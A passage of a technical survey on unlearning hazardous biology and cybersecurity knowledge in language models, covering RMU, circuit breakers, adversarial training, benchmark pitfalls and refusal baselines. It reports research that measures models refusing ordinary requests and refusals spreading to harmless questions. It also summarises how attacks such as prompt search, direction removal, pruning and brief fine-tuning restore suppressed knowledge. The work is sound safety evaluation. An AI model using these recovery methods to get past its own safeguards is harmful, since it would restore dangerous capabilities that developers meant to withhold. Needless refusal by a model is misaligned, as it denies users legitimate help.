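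The coefficient c sets how far away that point lies. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain term, and they used 1,200, 350 and 1,600 for the three models, in that order. These values are less lopsided than they look because the two terms start at very different sizes. The retain term is zero at first because the two models are identical. With c = 300, the forget term begins somewhere near 90,000 if the original activations are short by comparison. Both coefficients need tuning for each model. If α is too low, general ability suffers, and if it is too high, the hazardous activations hardly move.

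RMU alters only a small part of the network. Li and colleagues calculated the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr and Mixtral and at layer 15 of Yi. They updated only the MLPs in that layer and the two before it, which they regarded as the store of knowledge. They tried runs of 150 to 500 training batches, alternating between biology and cybersecurity. In Yi, the activations on the forget text rose sharply after about 200 steps.

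The target point lies in a random direction that is unrelated to ignorance. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues replaced that direction with a random one after finding that CUT's effect came from the increased size of the activations and not from the direction.

Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, that RMU lowers the model's confidence in its next token. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes RMU's main effect as flooding the residual stream with "junk". The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its results, so anything an early layer puts there reaches all later ones. According to the post, RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps part of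 the knowledge inaccessible even without the junk. Li and colleagues themselves conceded that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

#### The scores reported in 2024

Li and colleagues' original results made RMU the standard method for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Each cell below gives the scores before and after RMU. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the replies.

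| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr, all of which did much worse. LLMU, which is built around gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, so the model kept nearly all of its hazardous biology knowledge. It also cut MMLU to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00, leaving the model unable to hold a conversation. SCRUB, a method from image classification, left the biology score at 43.8%. They suggest that one reason for SCRUB's poor result may be that it needs most of the relevant training data, which nobody has for a subject like virology.

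RMU also generalised beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy was similar on these and the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

The average MMLU scores don't show RMU's main side effect, which was a loss of knowledge in subjects close to the forget set. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. Yi lost 35 points in virology and 38 in computer security. Both models lost about five points in college biology, which is a little further from the forget set. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so RMU had removed material that any medical student needs. This is a predictable result of using Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

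These are also scores for models that nobody had tampered with, and attacks later gave a less favourable picture.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU, but their goal was a model that can't complete a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. Their forget data are therefore harmful answers, and their retain data are ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for a model that already refuses, examples of refusals.

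A fixed random target has two disadvantages, in their account. It takes a lot of tuning to find the right c, and there is no reason to think that a random direction is the best one. They replaced it with a condition on the angle between the new and the original activations:

L_forget = max(0, cos(A_new, A_old))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original activations, and taking the maximum of the cosine and zero stops training from turning them further. The retain term is again the distance between the new and old activations, but it is not squared.

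The balance between the forget and retain terms shifts during training. At step t out of T, the forget term has the coefficient α(1 − t/2T) and the retain term has αt/2T. The forget coefficient falls from α to α/2 while the retain coefficient rises from zero to α/2, so training disrupts the harmful activations first and repairs the side effects as it proceeds. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B. They froze the model's original weights and trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to those weights.

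Zou and colleagues checked the effect by giving the protected model the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, its activations differed sharply from the original model's before it had generated anything. The activations also often grew much larger, although the loss does not require this, so the result resembles RMU's more than one would expect from the formula. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on their data, training failed to converge.

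Circuit breaking reduced Llama-3's general ability only slightly. Its MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3. Its compliance with harmful requests under a range of attacks fell by about 90%, but it also refused 6.2% of the ordinary user requests in one test, up from 2.2%. None of these tests shows whether the model lost any knowledge, and removing knowledge was not the aim. Circuit breaking counts as an unlearning method only when the forget data cover a field of knowledge rather than a type of answer.

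### Training against a simulated attacker

Latent adversarial training is used in addition to other methods. In the targeted version described by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training step begins with an automated adversary looking for a small change to the activations that makes the model reproduce the forget text. The program then updates the weights so that the model fails to reproduce the text even with that change in place. This reaches knowledge that the model has stopped expressing but still holds, because the adversary repeatedly makes the model express it. Added to a form of gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, the technique lowered the WMDP biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%, and added to RMU it lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%. Adding it to RMU also lowered the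 MMLU score by a further 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, a set of human examination questions, by a further 2.1. In total, RMU and the added training lowered the AGIEval score from 39.5% to 33.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the technique hard to set up, with results that depended on the data, the layers and the permitted size of the change. They tried it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

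Tamper-resistant training uses a stronger simulated attacker, who changes the model's weights instead of its activations. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, in which the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives it. This addresses the threat that Li and colleagues left open for RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues report that their safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and that the model kept its benign capabilities. That is a fairly short attack, comparable to the 500 steps that Lee, Foote and colleagues used to restore Korean. The simulated attacks also require more computation during training, and they offer less assurance against an attacker who trains for longer or in a different way.

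### No ignorant model to compare against

All these methods edit a finished model with a small labelled set of texts. The editing takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on two GPUs, and each of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours. But someone has to decide which texts to label "forget" and which "retain", and how the model treats everything in between depends on how the training generalises, as with the drop in virology under RMU.

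None of the losses compares the model being trained with one that never saw the forget text. Gradient ascent uses no second model, while NPO, RMU and circuit breaking use the original model, which still has the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The original is a good reference for how the model should behave on retain text. On forget text, comparison with the original only measures how far the model has moved, and its answers can change a lot without becoming more like those of a model that never saw the text.

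Zhang and colleagues used TOFU to measure how far a model's predictions on the forget set moved from its original predictions. This distance grew sharply under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. The NPO model was much closer to the retrained reference model. Some earlier methods had included a loss term to maximise this distance, which Zhang and colleagues advise against. They could tell that more distance was worse only because TOFU, unlike WMDP, supplies a retrained model for comparison.

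## Measuring what a model still knows

The two usual benchmarks, WMDP for hazardous knowledge and MMLU for general ability, can mislead even before anyone attacks the model. A model can score well on WMDP without knowing the subject, and it can score poorly even though it still knows the subject or because it no longer works at all.

### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. Language models can exploit such patterns too. When the researchers showed three models the four options without the question, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, and its training data end before the benchmark came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

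O'Brien and colleagues made two repairs. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. This subset is better but still partly guessable. Subtracting the 405 from the number Llama 3.3 got right without seeing the questions shows that it must have got about a third of the 868 right that way too.

The second repair hides the options. In this *cloze* format, the researcher gives the model only the question and calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

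score(a) = (1/n) · sum of log p(each token of a | the question and the answer so far)

Here n is the number of tokens in answer a. Without the division by n, long answers would score lower simply because their scores multiply more probabilities. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. This format doesn't suit questions such as "Which of the following is the most...?", and removing 197 of these left 1,076 questions.

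| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 others | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The cloze format probably understates what a model knows. A model may know a fact and still assign a higher probability to a wrong answer because that answer uses more common words. Multiple choice tends to overstate knowledge, which is a good reason to use both formats.

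Shortcuts also change the meaning of a low score. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on their most strictly filtered data still got 39.9% on the full set, and 34.7% on the 868 questions. To check whether filtering had merely left a model unused to the test format, they further trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and each gained only about two points. If a model that has missed most of the relevant text scores around 40%, an unlearned model that scores 25% is doing worse than an ignorant one would, because it fails to use even the clues that require no biology. The usual target of 25% is therefore too low for the full benchmark.

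### Written answers and answer probabilities

A model trained to refuse may still contain the knowledge to answer every WMDP question, yet score zero when a researcher grades its written replies. This grading would credit refusal fine-tuning with removing knowledge that it had only kept out of the replies, making any comparison with unlearning unfair.

Researchers therefore usually take the model's answer from its next-token probabilities. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes the procedure. The prompt lists the question and options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher picks whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest raw score as the next token. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the start of a refusal, 0.02 to C, and less to the other letters, its answer counts as C. Refusal training may greatly lower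 the scores of all four letters without changing their order.

Letter probabilities are an imperfect measure, however. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, they often disagree with the written answer, depend more on the prompt's layout than written answers do, and favour certain options regardless of content. The paper raises the most doubt about their reliability on topics where a refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU. Both papers concern how a model behaves towards users, and the written answer is the right thing to grade for that purpose. When measuring knowledge, a high letter score from a model that refuses is good evidence that it has the knowledge, while a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

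In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, an early warning about unlearning, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then changed only the prompts. Some prompts began with five worked questions on an unrelated subject, such as elementary mathematics. Others presented the question in translation, with its technical terms replaced, or as a poem. The most effective prompts raised accuracy more than tenfold in two cases.

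Their accuracy figures treat an unanswered question as wrong, which is why some of them start far below the 25% expected from guessing. They also report accuracy on answered questions alone. Dividing one figure by the other gives the share of questions that the model answered:

| Model, method and WMDP subject | Accuracy, plain → best prompt | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
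| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% |

Most of the increase came from models answering questions they had previously left unanswered, and their accuracy on answered questions mostly fell. Doshi and Stickland contributed to this by looking for versions that scored below 20%, since a model that answers every question can hardly score so low. Even so, LLMU's Llama model got about half of its answers right, so it had kept much of the knowledge. The evidence against RMU is weaker because its answers were not far above chance, although a statistical test indicated that the models weren't answering at random.

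*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) found much less recovery from worked examples. The unlearned models mostly scored near 25% to begin with, so getting them to answer could add little. With examples added, models from four of the five unlearning methods scored between 24% and 29% on WMDP biology. The exception was ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice. The Zephyr model unlearned with ELM rose from 26.6% to 55.8% when given worked examples from MMLU biology.

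Examples could even make an unlearned model worse. A Zephyr model treated with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, answered 67 of 100 harmless biology questions correctly without examples and 25 with them. Several other models also dropped to exactly 25, as expected if they chose the same letter every time.

### Rewording, overlap and derived knowledge

An unlearning method may remove a model's response to particular sentences without removing the underlying fact. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on questions that expressed the same content differently. The models also appeared to forget more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones, so a researcher could make a method look better by choosing that format.

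A question can also test for a fact indirectly. A model may fail to name a person's birthplace but still name the river that runs through it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried such multi-step questions on three models and six unlearning methods, and found that the answers revealed supposedly forgotten facts.

Multiple choice may rank methods in the wrong order, too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) cites WMDP scores of 31.2% for RMU, 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, which make RMU look best. But when the researchers used decoders to generate free-form answers from the models' internal activations, RMU leaked more than the other two. Only someone with the weights can do this, so the result matters mainly for open-weight models. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and likewise concluded that multiple choice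 often overstates success. Multiple choice can also hide damage to general ability, since a model may still pick the right letter when its free answers have deteriorated. They recommend grading open answers as well.

#### Harmless questions near the forget set

Some real questions involve both hazardous and harmless knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. To test such mixed questions at scale, they joined a hazardous question to an unrelated harmless one and measured how much the unlearned model's answer to the harmless question overlapped with the original model's. For Zephyr after gradient ascent with a retain term, the overlap was 0.29 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.08 when it followed a hazardous one. One such model could still give a mostly usable statement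 of Euler's theorem, but not after a question about cloning norovirus. They report no matching figure for the original model, so asking two questions together may itself account for part of the drop.

Another test replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set. An algebra question might, for example, include the name of a viral protein among its options. This shouldn't make the question harder, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Models trained with gradient ascent and NPO were hardly affected, perhaps because those methods had made the terms less probable, which made the wrong option easier to reject. Hazardous vocabulary apparently disrupts the RMU model whatever the question is about.

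Diamant and colleagues tested harmless knowledge closer to the forget set. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, covering the same specialisms as WMDP. The results for Zephyr after RMU show how much the usual tests miss:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| MMLU, high-school and college biology | 72.0% | 69.2% |
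| Safe biology questions close to WMDP | 98.0% | 47.0% |

A drop of 51 points is too large to be due to chance on a 100-question test. However, the original Llama-3-8B got all 100 biology questions right, even though they are supposed to be at PhD level. The questions may be easier than intended, or their options may give the answers away, as in WMDP. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions.

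Averages can also hide damage within a subject. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) divided cybersecurity into separate concepts, such as how attackers first get into a system and how they stay there. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores on these concepts as intended, but also on concepts the models were supposed to keep.

#### Text derived from the forget set

Jia and colleagues looked for knowledge that a model could have derived from the forget set but that the set doesn't state in the same words. A fan's story based on a novel is an example. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set, generated sentences that this training had made more probable, and kept the ones whose internal representations were far from those of the forget set. They then used seven measures to score 18 models, unlearned with NPO or RMU, on the original and the derived sentences. The two sets of scores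 differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of comparisons, and the derived sentences usually scored as less forgotten.

Whether the derived sentences looked more or less forgotten depended on the measure. On WMDP biology, one that adjusts for how easily a text can be compressed made them look more forgotten in all six models. Jia and colleagues also designed the sentences to expose weak measures, so the 61.1% figure is a poor guide to how often a measure would fail on ordinary text. It does show that a good score on the forget set alone can't establish that derived knowledge is gone.

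### How a broken model passes for a well-protected one

A model that answers every question with the same letter scores about 25% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. No jailbreak raises its score, because the model can no longer use the knowledge it has. It therefore looks perfectly protected if it is tested only on hazardous knowledge.

Diamant and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model scored 26.6% on WMDP cybersecurity after RMU, and none of three jailbreaks raised this. By their measure it was the most robust cybersecurity model they tested. But its MMLU score had fallen from 60.1% to 23.0%, slightly worse than guessing, so the low WMDP score likely reflects a broader loss of performance.

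*Perplexity* can reveal this kind of damage without test questions. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. In Doshi and Stickland's tests on web text, the original Zephyr scored 7.9. After they used RMU to remove general biology, it scored 10.3. After LLMU, it scored about two billion, which means it gave the correct tokens almost no probability.

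Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to separate targeted change from general collapse by examining the weights. They use three sets of text: the forget set, an *adjacent* set from the same field that the model should keep, and general Wikipedia text. For each set C they calculate how sensitive the model's loss L is to each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

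They compare the full list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift(C) = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ ÷ ‖F_before(C)‖ × 100%

A well-targeted method should produce a large shift on the forget set and small shifts on the adjacent set and general text. Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. If every shift is below 1.5%, they count the method as having done nothing. If the shift on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters as large as the larger of the shifts on the forget and adjacent sets, the method was "globally destructive". In the remaining cases, the change was "partially localized" if the forget set shifted more than the adjacent set, and "collateral dominant" if it didn't.

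They tested twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP. The table gives four of them, with the relative loss of accuracy on WMDP and on nearby MMLU subjects:

| Method | Class | Shift: forget / adjacent / general | Accuracy lost: WMDP / nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | 48% / 28% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9% | 29% / 16% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.2% / 6.9% / 15.3% | 55% / 57% |
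| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.8% / 4.7% / 11.4% | 55% / 59% |

The two destructive methods beat RMU if judged only by WMDP accuracy. When Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned the models to restore the lost knowledge, RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while the three destructive methods they attacked regained at most about one. Those three regained so little because the models had collapsed and a short attack couldn't repair them, not because the methods had removed the knowledge more thoroughly. Three other methods also regained almost nothing, because they had barely changed the model.

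TRIAGE is more convincing as a test for collapse than as a measure of precision. RMU was the only method in the "partially localized" class on this model, and the error ranges of its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. It fell into a different class on Zephyr and had no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B. Across the twelve methods, the gap between the forget and adjacent shifts had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in accuracy, so the shifts can't replace a test of nearby subjects. Large shifts on general text did coincide with severe losses of general accuracy. This makes them believable, but it also means that an MMLU score and a perplexity check would usually detect a collapse with less effort. Ataee and Triantafillou themselves say that a shift shows only that the model changed, not that it lost the knowledge.

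### A procedure for checking an unlearned model

A developer can run the checks below without modifying the weights. They should compare each score with the original model's, and also compare the scores on hazardous questions with those of a retrained or filtered model if there is one. The collapse check should come first, because the other results mean little if the model fails it.

| Check | How to do it | Failure it catches |
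|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Use the 868 less guessable WMDP biology questions, score the letter probabilities, and repeat with reworded and translated questions | Refusals that look like ignorance, and forgetting limited to one wording |
| Cloze or open answers | Score each answer without showing the options, or grade free text | Scores inflated by clues in the options, and knowledge that multiple choice misses |
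| Near-subject test | Ask safe specialist questions from the same field, and report them separately | Loss of useful knowledge that an average hides |
| General test | Use MMLU without the related subjects, plus a conversation test | Loss of ability in unrelated subjects |
| Collapse check | Measure perplexity on ordinary text, read some replies, and count how often the model picks each letter | A broken model that scores low on hazardous questions and appears to resist attacks |

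## Unlearning against refusal fine-tuning

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning resists attack better than refusal fine-tuning by running the same attacks on two unlearned models, one trained with NPO and one with RMU, and a refusal-trained model. The attacks recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from all three. In biology, NPO resisted the attacks best and RMU worst, with refusal fine-tuning in between. Later experiments also recovered hazardous knowledge from both unlearned and refusal-trained models, but the methods ranked differently.

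### Building a refusal baseline

Ordinary safety training covers many kinds of harmful request, so it is a poor comparison for unlearning, which targets one subject. Łucki and colleagues therefore trained copies of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on biology alone or on cybersecurity alone. They used GPT-4o mini to write about 10,000 four-option questions from each of WMDP's forget and retain sets. The training taught the models to prefer one of 80 differently worded refusals to the correct option when a question was hazardous, and the correct option to a refusal when it was harmless. Half of the training examples were hazardous questions, a quarter were harmless ones, and a quarter came from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. Without the harmless questions, the models might have learned to refuse any multiple-choice question.

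A refusal baseline can also fail because of how the text is formatted. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. One early version, trained only on text with these markers, scored 28.7% on WMDP biology when the questions had the markers and 46.8% when they didn't. Another, trained only on text without them, scored 26.2% without the markers and 38.2% with them. Łucki and colleagues then put the markers on half of the training examples. Without this step, unlearning might have looked better than refusal fine-tuning only because of the formatting.

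### One loss, with and without the refusal

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by dropping the preferred answer. Writing the two losses side by side shows what the refusal adds. For each hazardous question, let

r_answer = p_now(correct answer) ÷ p_original(correct answer)

r_refusal = p_now(refusal) ÷ p_original(refusal)

The DPO loss is

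L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · log r_refusal − β · log r_answer)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Substituting this into the loss gives

L_DPO = (1/β) · average of log(1 + (r_answer ÷ r_refusal)^β)

Now ignore the refusal by setting r_refusal to 1. What remains is the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor of 2:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r_answer^β)

DPO training can therefore succeed either by making the hazardous answer less probable or by making the refusal more probable and leaving the answer alone. Suppose a refusal becomes a million times more probable, which is easy if the original model almost never refused such questions. With β = 0.1, the value Łucki and colleagues used for biology, the pressure on the hazardous answer falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though that answer is as probable as before. Under NPO, the pressure would not have fallen. This is a reason to expect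 NPO to disturb the knowledge more than DPO does. A simpler kind of refusal training, which uses "I don't know" as the target answer and ordinary training loss, puts no direct pressure on the hazardous answer.

The training data narrow this difference, however. The rejected answer was the correct option and its letter, so DPO directly lowered the probability of the right letter on questions in WMDP's own format. Most refusal training uses written requests and might leave the model's ranking of the four answer letters unchanged. This DPO baseline therefore probably lowers WMDP scores more than the refusal training in a typical released model does. NPO had the same advantage because it trained on the same hazardous questions, but RMU did not, because Li and colleagues had trained the public RMU model on plain text.

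### What the attacks recovered

Łucki and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge in five ways:

- The activation-reading test converts each layer's activations into scores for the four letters, as if that layer were the last. It measures whether the answer is already visible partway through the model.
- Direction removal estimates how the protection shifts the activations on hazardous questions, then subtracts that shift while the model runs. It measures how far the protection depends on one consistent change.
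- Pruning deletes the few weights that seem to matter for the protection and not for general ability. These were 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.
- The prompt test uses an automated search for a piece of text that raises the score when it precedes a question. The search needs the weights, but the resulting text works as an ordinary prompt.
- Fine-tuning measures how little further training brings the knowledge back.

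The scores are easier to compare as a share of the original model's knowledge above the 25% expected from guessing:

share = (score − 25) ÷ (64.4 − 25)

| Test on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (unprotected model: 64.4%) | 29.9% (share 12%) | 29.5% (11%) | 27.9% (7%) |
| Reading activations, best layer | 31.8% (17%) | 38.6% (35%) | 48.2% (59%) |
| Direction removal | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (51%) | 50.7% (65%) |
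| Pruning | 54.0% (74%) | 40.4% (39%) | 50.4% (64%) |
| Prompt found by search | 53.9% (73%) | 46.0% (53%) | 49.0% (61%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget examples | 62.4% (95%) | 47.4% (57%) | 57.3% (82%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain examples | 61.6% (93%) | 52.7% (70%) | 57.0% (81%) |
| MMLU, no attack (unprotected model: 58.1%) | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The fine-tuning results weaken the case for unlearning the most. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set restored at least 70% of the above-chance score under every method, and with 1,000 examples all three models recovered completely. Unlearning and refusal fine-tuning had both mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

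RMU reduced general ability the least, and the activation-reading test recovered almost nothing from it, but it was also the easiest to undo. Both results follow from the fixed shift that RMU adds to the activations. The shift masks the information the test is meant to detect, and subtracting it fully restores the original score. A developer who relied on the activation-reading test would have chosen the model most vulnerable to every other attack.

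NPO was the most resistant method in every test except the reading of activations, where RMU did better. Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though they noted the damage to general ability. NPO lost 6.0 points on MMLU, compared with 1.0 for RMU and 8.4 for DPO. DPO's loss is large for refusal training, possibly because the refusals spread beyond the intended subject. The DPO model trained on biology scored only 28.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and the one trained on cybersecurity scored 41.6%, compared with 37.0% and 41.1% for NPO. A developer worried about weapons might welcome some of this spread, but it doesn't show that the model has lost any knowledge of chemistry.

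For someone who can only write prompts, the relevant scores are 46.0% for NPO and 49.0% for DPO. With 1,273 questions, chance alone could produce that gap. The prompt test also overstates what such a person would gain from the RMU model, because the text that raised its score most did not always restore coherent writing, and explaining a procedure is harder than choosing the right multiple-choice answer.

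### Why the ranking is uncertain

The experiment used one seven-billion-parameter model and one refusal fine-tuning setup, and it measured recovered knowledge with multiple-choice questions. NPO used ten times DPO's learning rate and three passes over the data instead of two, so some of its extra resistance may come from heavier training. The fine-tuning attacks used plain text for RMU and multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO, which weakens any comparison with RMU but not the one between NPO and DPO.

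Łucki and colleagues also repeated the tests with chat markers and on cybersecurity, and NPO's lead over DPO was less consistent there:

| Setting (unprotected score) | Prompt found by search: RMU / NPO / DPO | Five forget examples: RMU / NPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (64.4%) | 53.9% / 46.0% / 49.0% | 62.4% / 47.4% / 57.3% |
| Biology with chat markers (63.5%) | 51.4% / 49.4% / 47.8% | 60.3% / 47.6% / 60.7% |
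| Cybersecurity (42.6%) | 35.3% / 37.0% / 36.7% | 41.7% / 40.0% / 40.0% |

NPO was clearly harder than DPO to undo by fine-tuning in biology, with or without the markers, but it had no such advantage in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity comparison is fairer because the two methods left models with almost the same general ability, with MMLU scores of 55.2% and 55.0%. It is also noisier, because the original model scored only 17.6 points above chance in cybersecurity.

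Direction removal also favoured the attacker, because Łucki and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing each protected model with the original Zephyr, which someone who downloads only the protected model doesn't have. When they used harmless text as the comparison instead, the best scores were 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO. RMU's particular weakness to this attack largely disappeared.

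### Later comparisons of NPO and DPO

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They trained their own versions of the three methods on Zephyr and repeated most of the attacks. They used two retain terms, KL and MSE, with NPO and DPO. Both terms keep the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

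| Model | MMLU | MMLU with a hazardous term in one option | Biology after direction removal | Biology after pruning | Biology after prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected (WMDP biology: 64.5%) | 58.4% | 59.8% | – | – | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 30.9% |
| NPO with KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 32.2% |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 61.0% | 55.9% | 52.9% |
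| DPO with KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 43.4% |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 33.5% |

NPO was no harder to undo than DPO here, and direction removal recovered slightly more from NPO than from DPO. These NPO models had also kept more general ability than the one Łucki and colleagues trained. Some of NPO's resistance in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from damage to the model's general ability, although the two experiments also used different retain terms. In the prompt results, changing only NPO's retain term moved its score from 32.2% to 52.9%, a wider gap than most of those between methods, so a single training run of each method is weak evidence for a ranking.

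Dang and colleagues also measured how the methods affect innocent users. They repeated Hu and colleagues' test, placing the hazardous term "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong options of MMLU questions, and scores fell under every method. One DPO model dropped to chance. NPO had been almost unaffected in the earlier test, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the training. Unlearning shares the false-alarm problem of refusal training, since a harmless question that mentions a virus can confuse both kinds of model.

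#### Written answers

The ranking changes again when the models write their own answers. Fan and colleagues gave their Llama-3-8B models WMDP biology questions without the multiple-choice options, and a separate model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 2% after NPO, 16% after RMU and 24% after DPO.

Unlearning does much better than refusal fine-tuning by this measure, but much of NPO's success came from the model producing broken text. The paper's example is a meaningless string repeated over and over. NPO's MMLU score was 46%, against 60% for RMU. DPO did little better than NPO on MMLU, but it left the model about as good as the original at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems. The damage from NPO was even clearer on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which solved none of the arithmetic problems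 after NPO and 90% of them after RMU.

A related method called IDK+AP trains the model to say "I don't know" to hazardous questions and to answer harmless ones normally. Only 7% of its replies implied the correct answer, and jailbreaks hardly changed its multiple-choice score. In the paper's text, DPO is described as the best refusal method on written answers, but the table shows IDK+AP well ahead. General ability again suffered, and IDK+AP did markedly worse on it than DPO. Fan and colleagues suspected that IDK+AP pushed the model too hard to refuse. Training briefly with DPO first preserved more ability and kept the forgetting effective, which supports their explanation for this pair of methods.

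The same study contradicts the earlier finding that RMU is the easiest method to undo with unrelated text. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on three unrelated tasks, one on arithmetic and two on sentence classification. The RMU model then scored between 32% and 36% on WMDP, close to its 32% before the attack, while the NPO model rose from 36% to between 53% and 70%. The results may differ because these tasks had nothing to do with biology, whereas the retain examples of Łucki and colleagues were general biology questions and texts. However, the model and the amount of training also differed.

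### Harmful requests instead of hazardous facts

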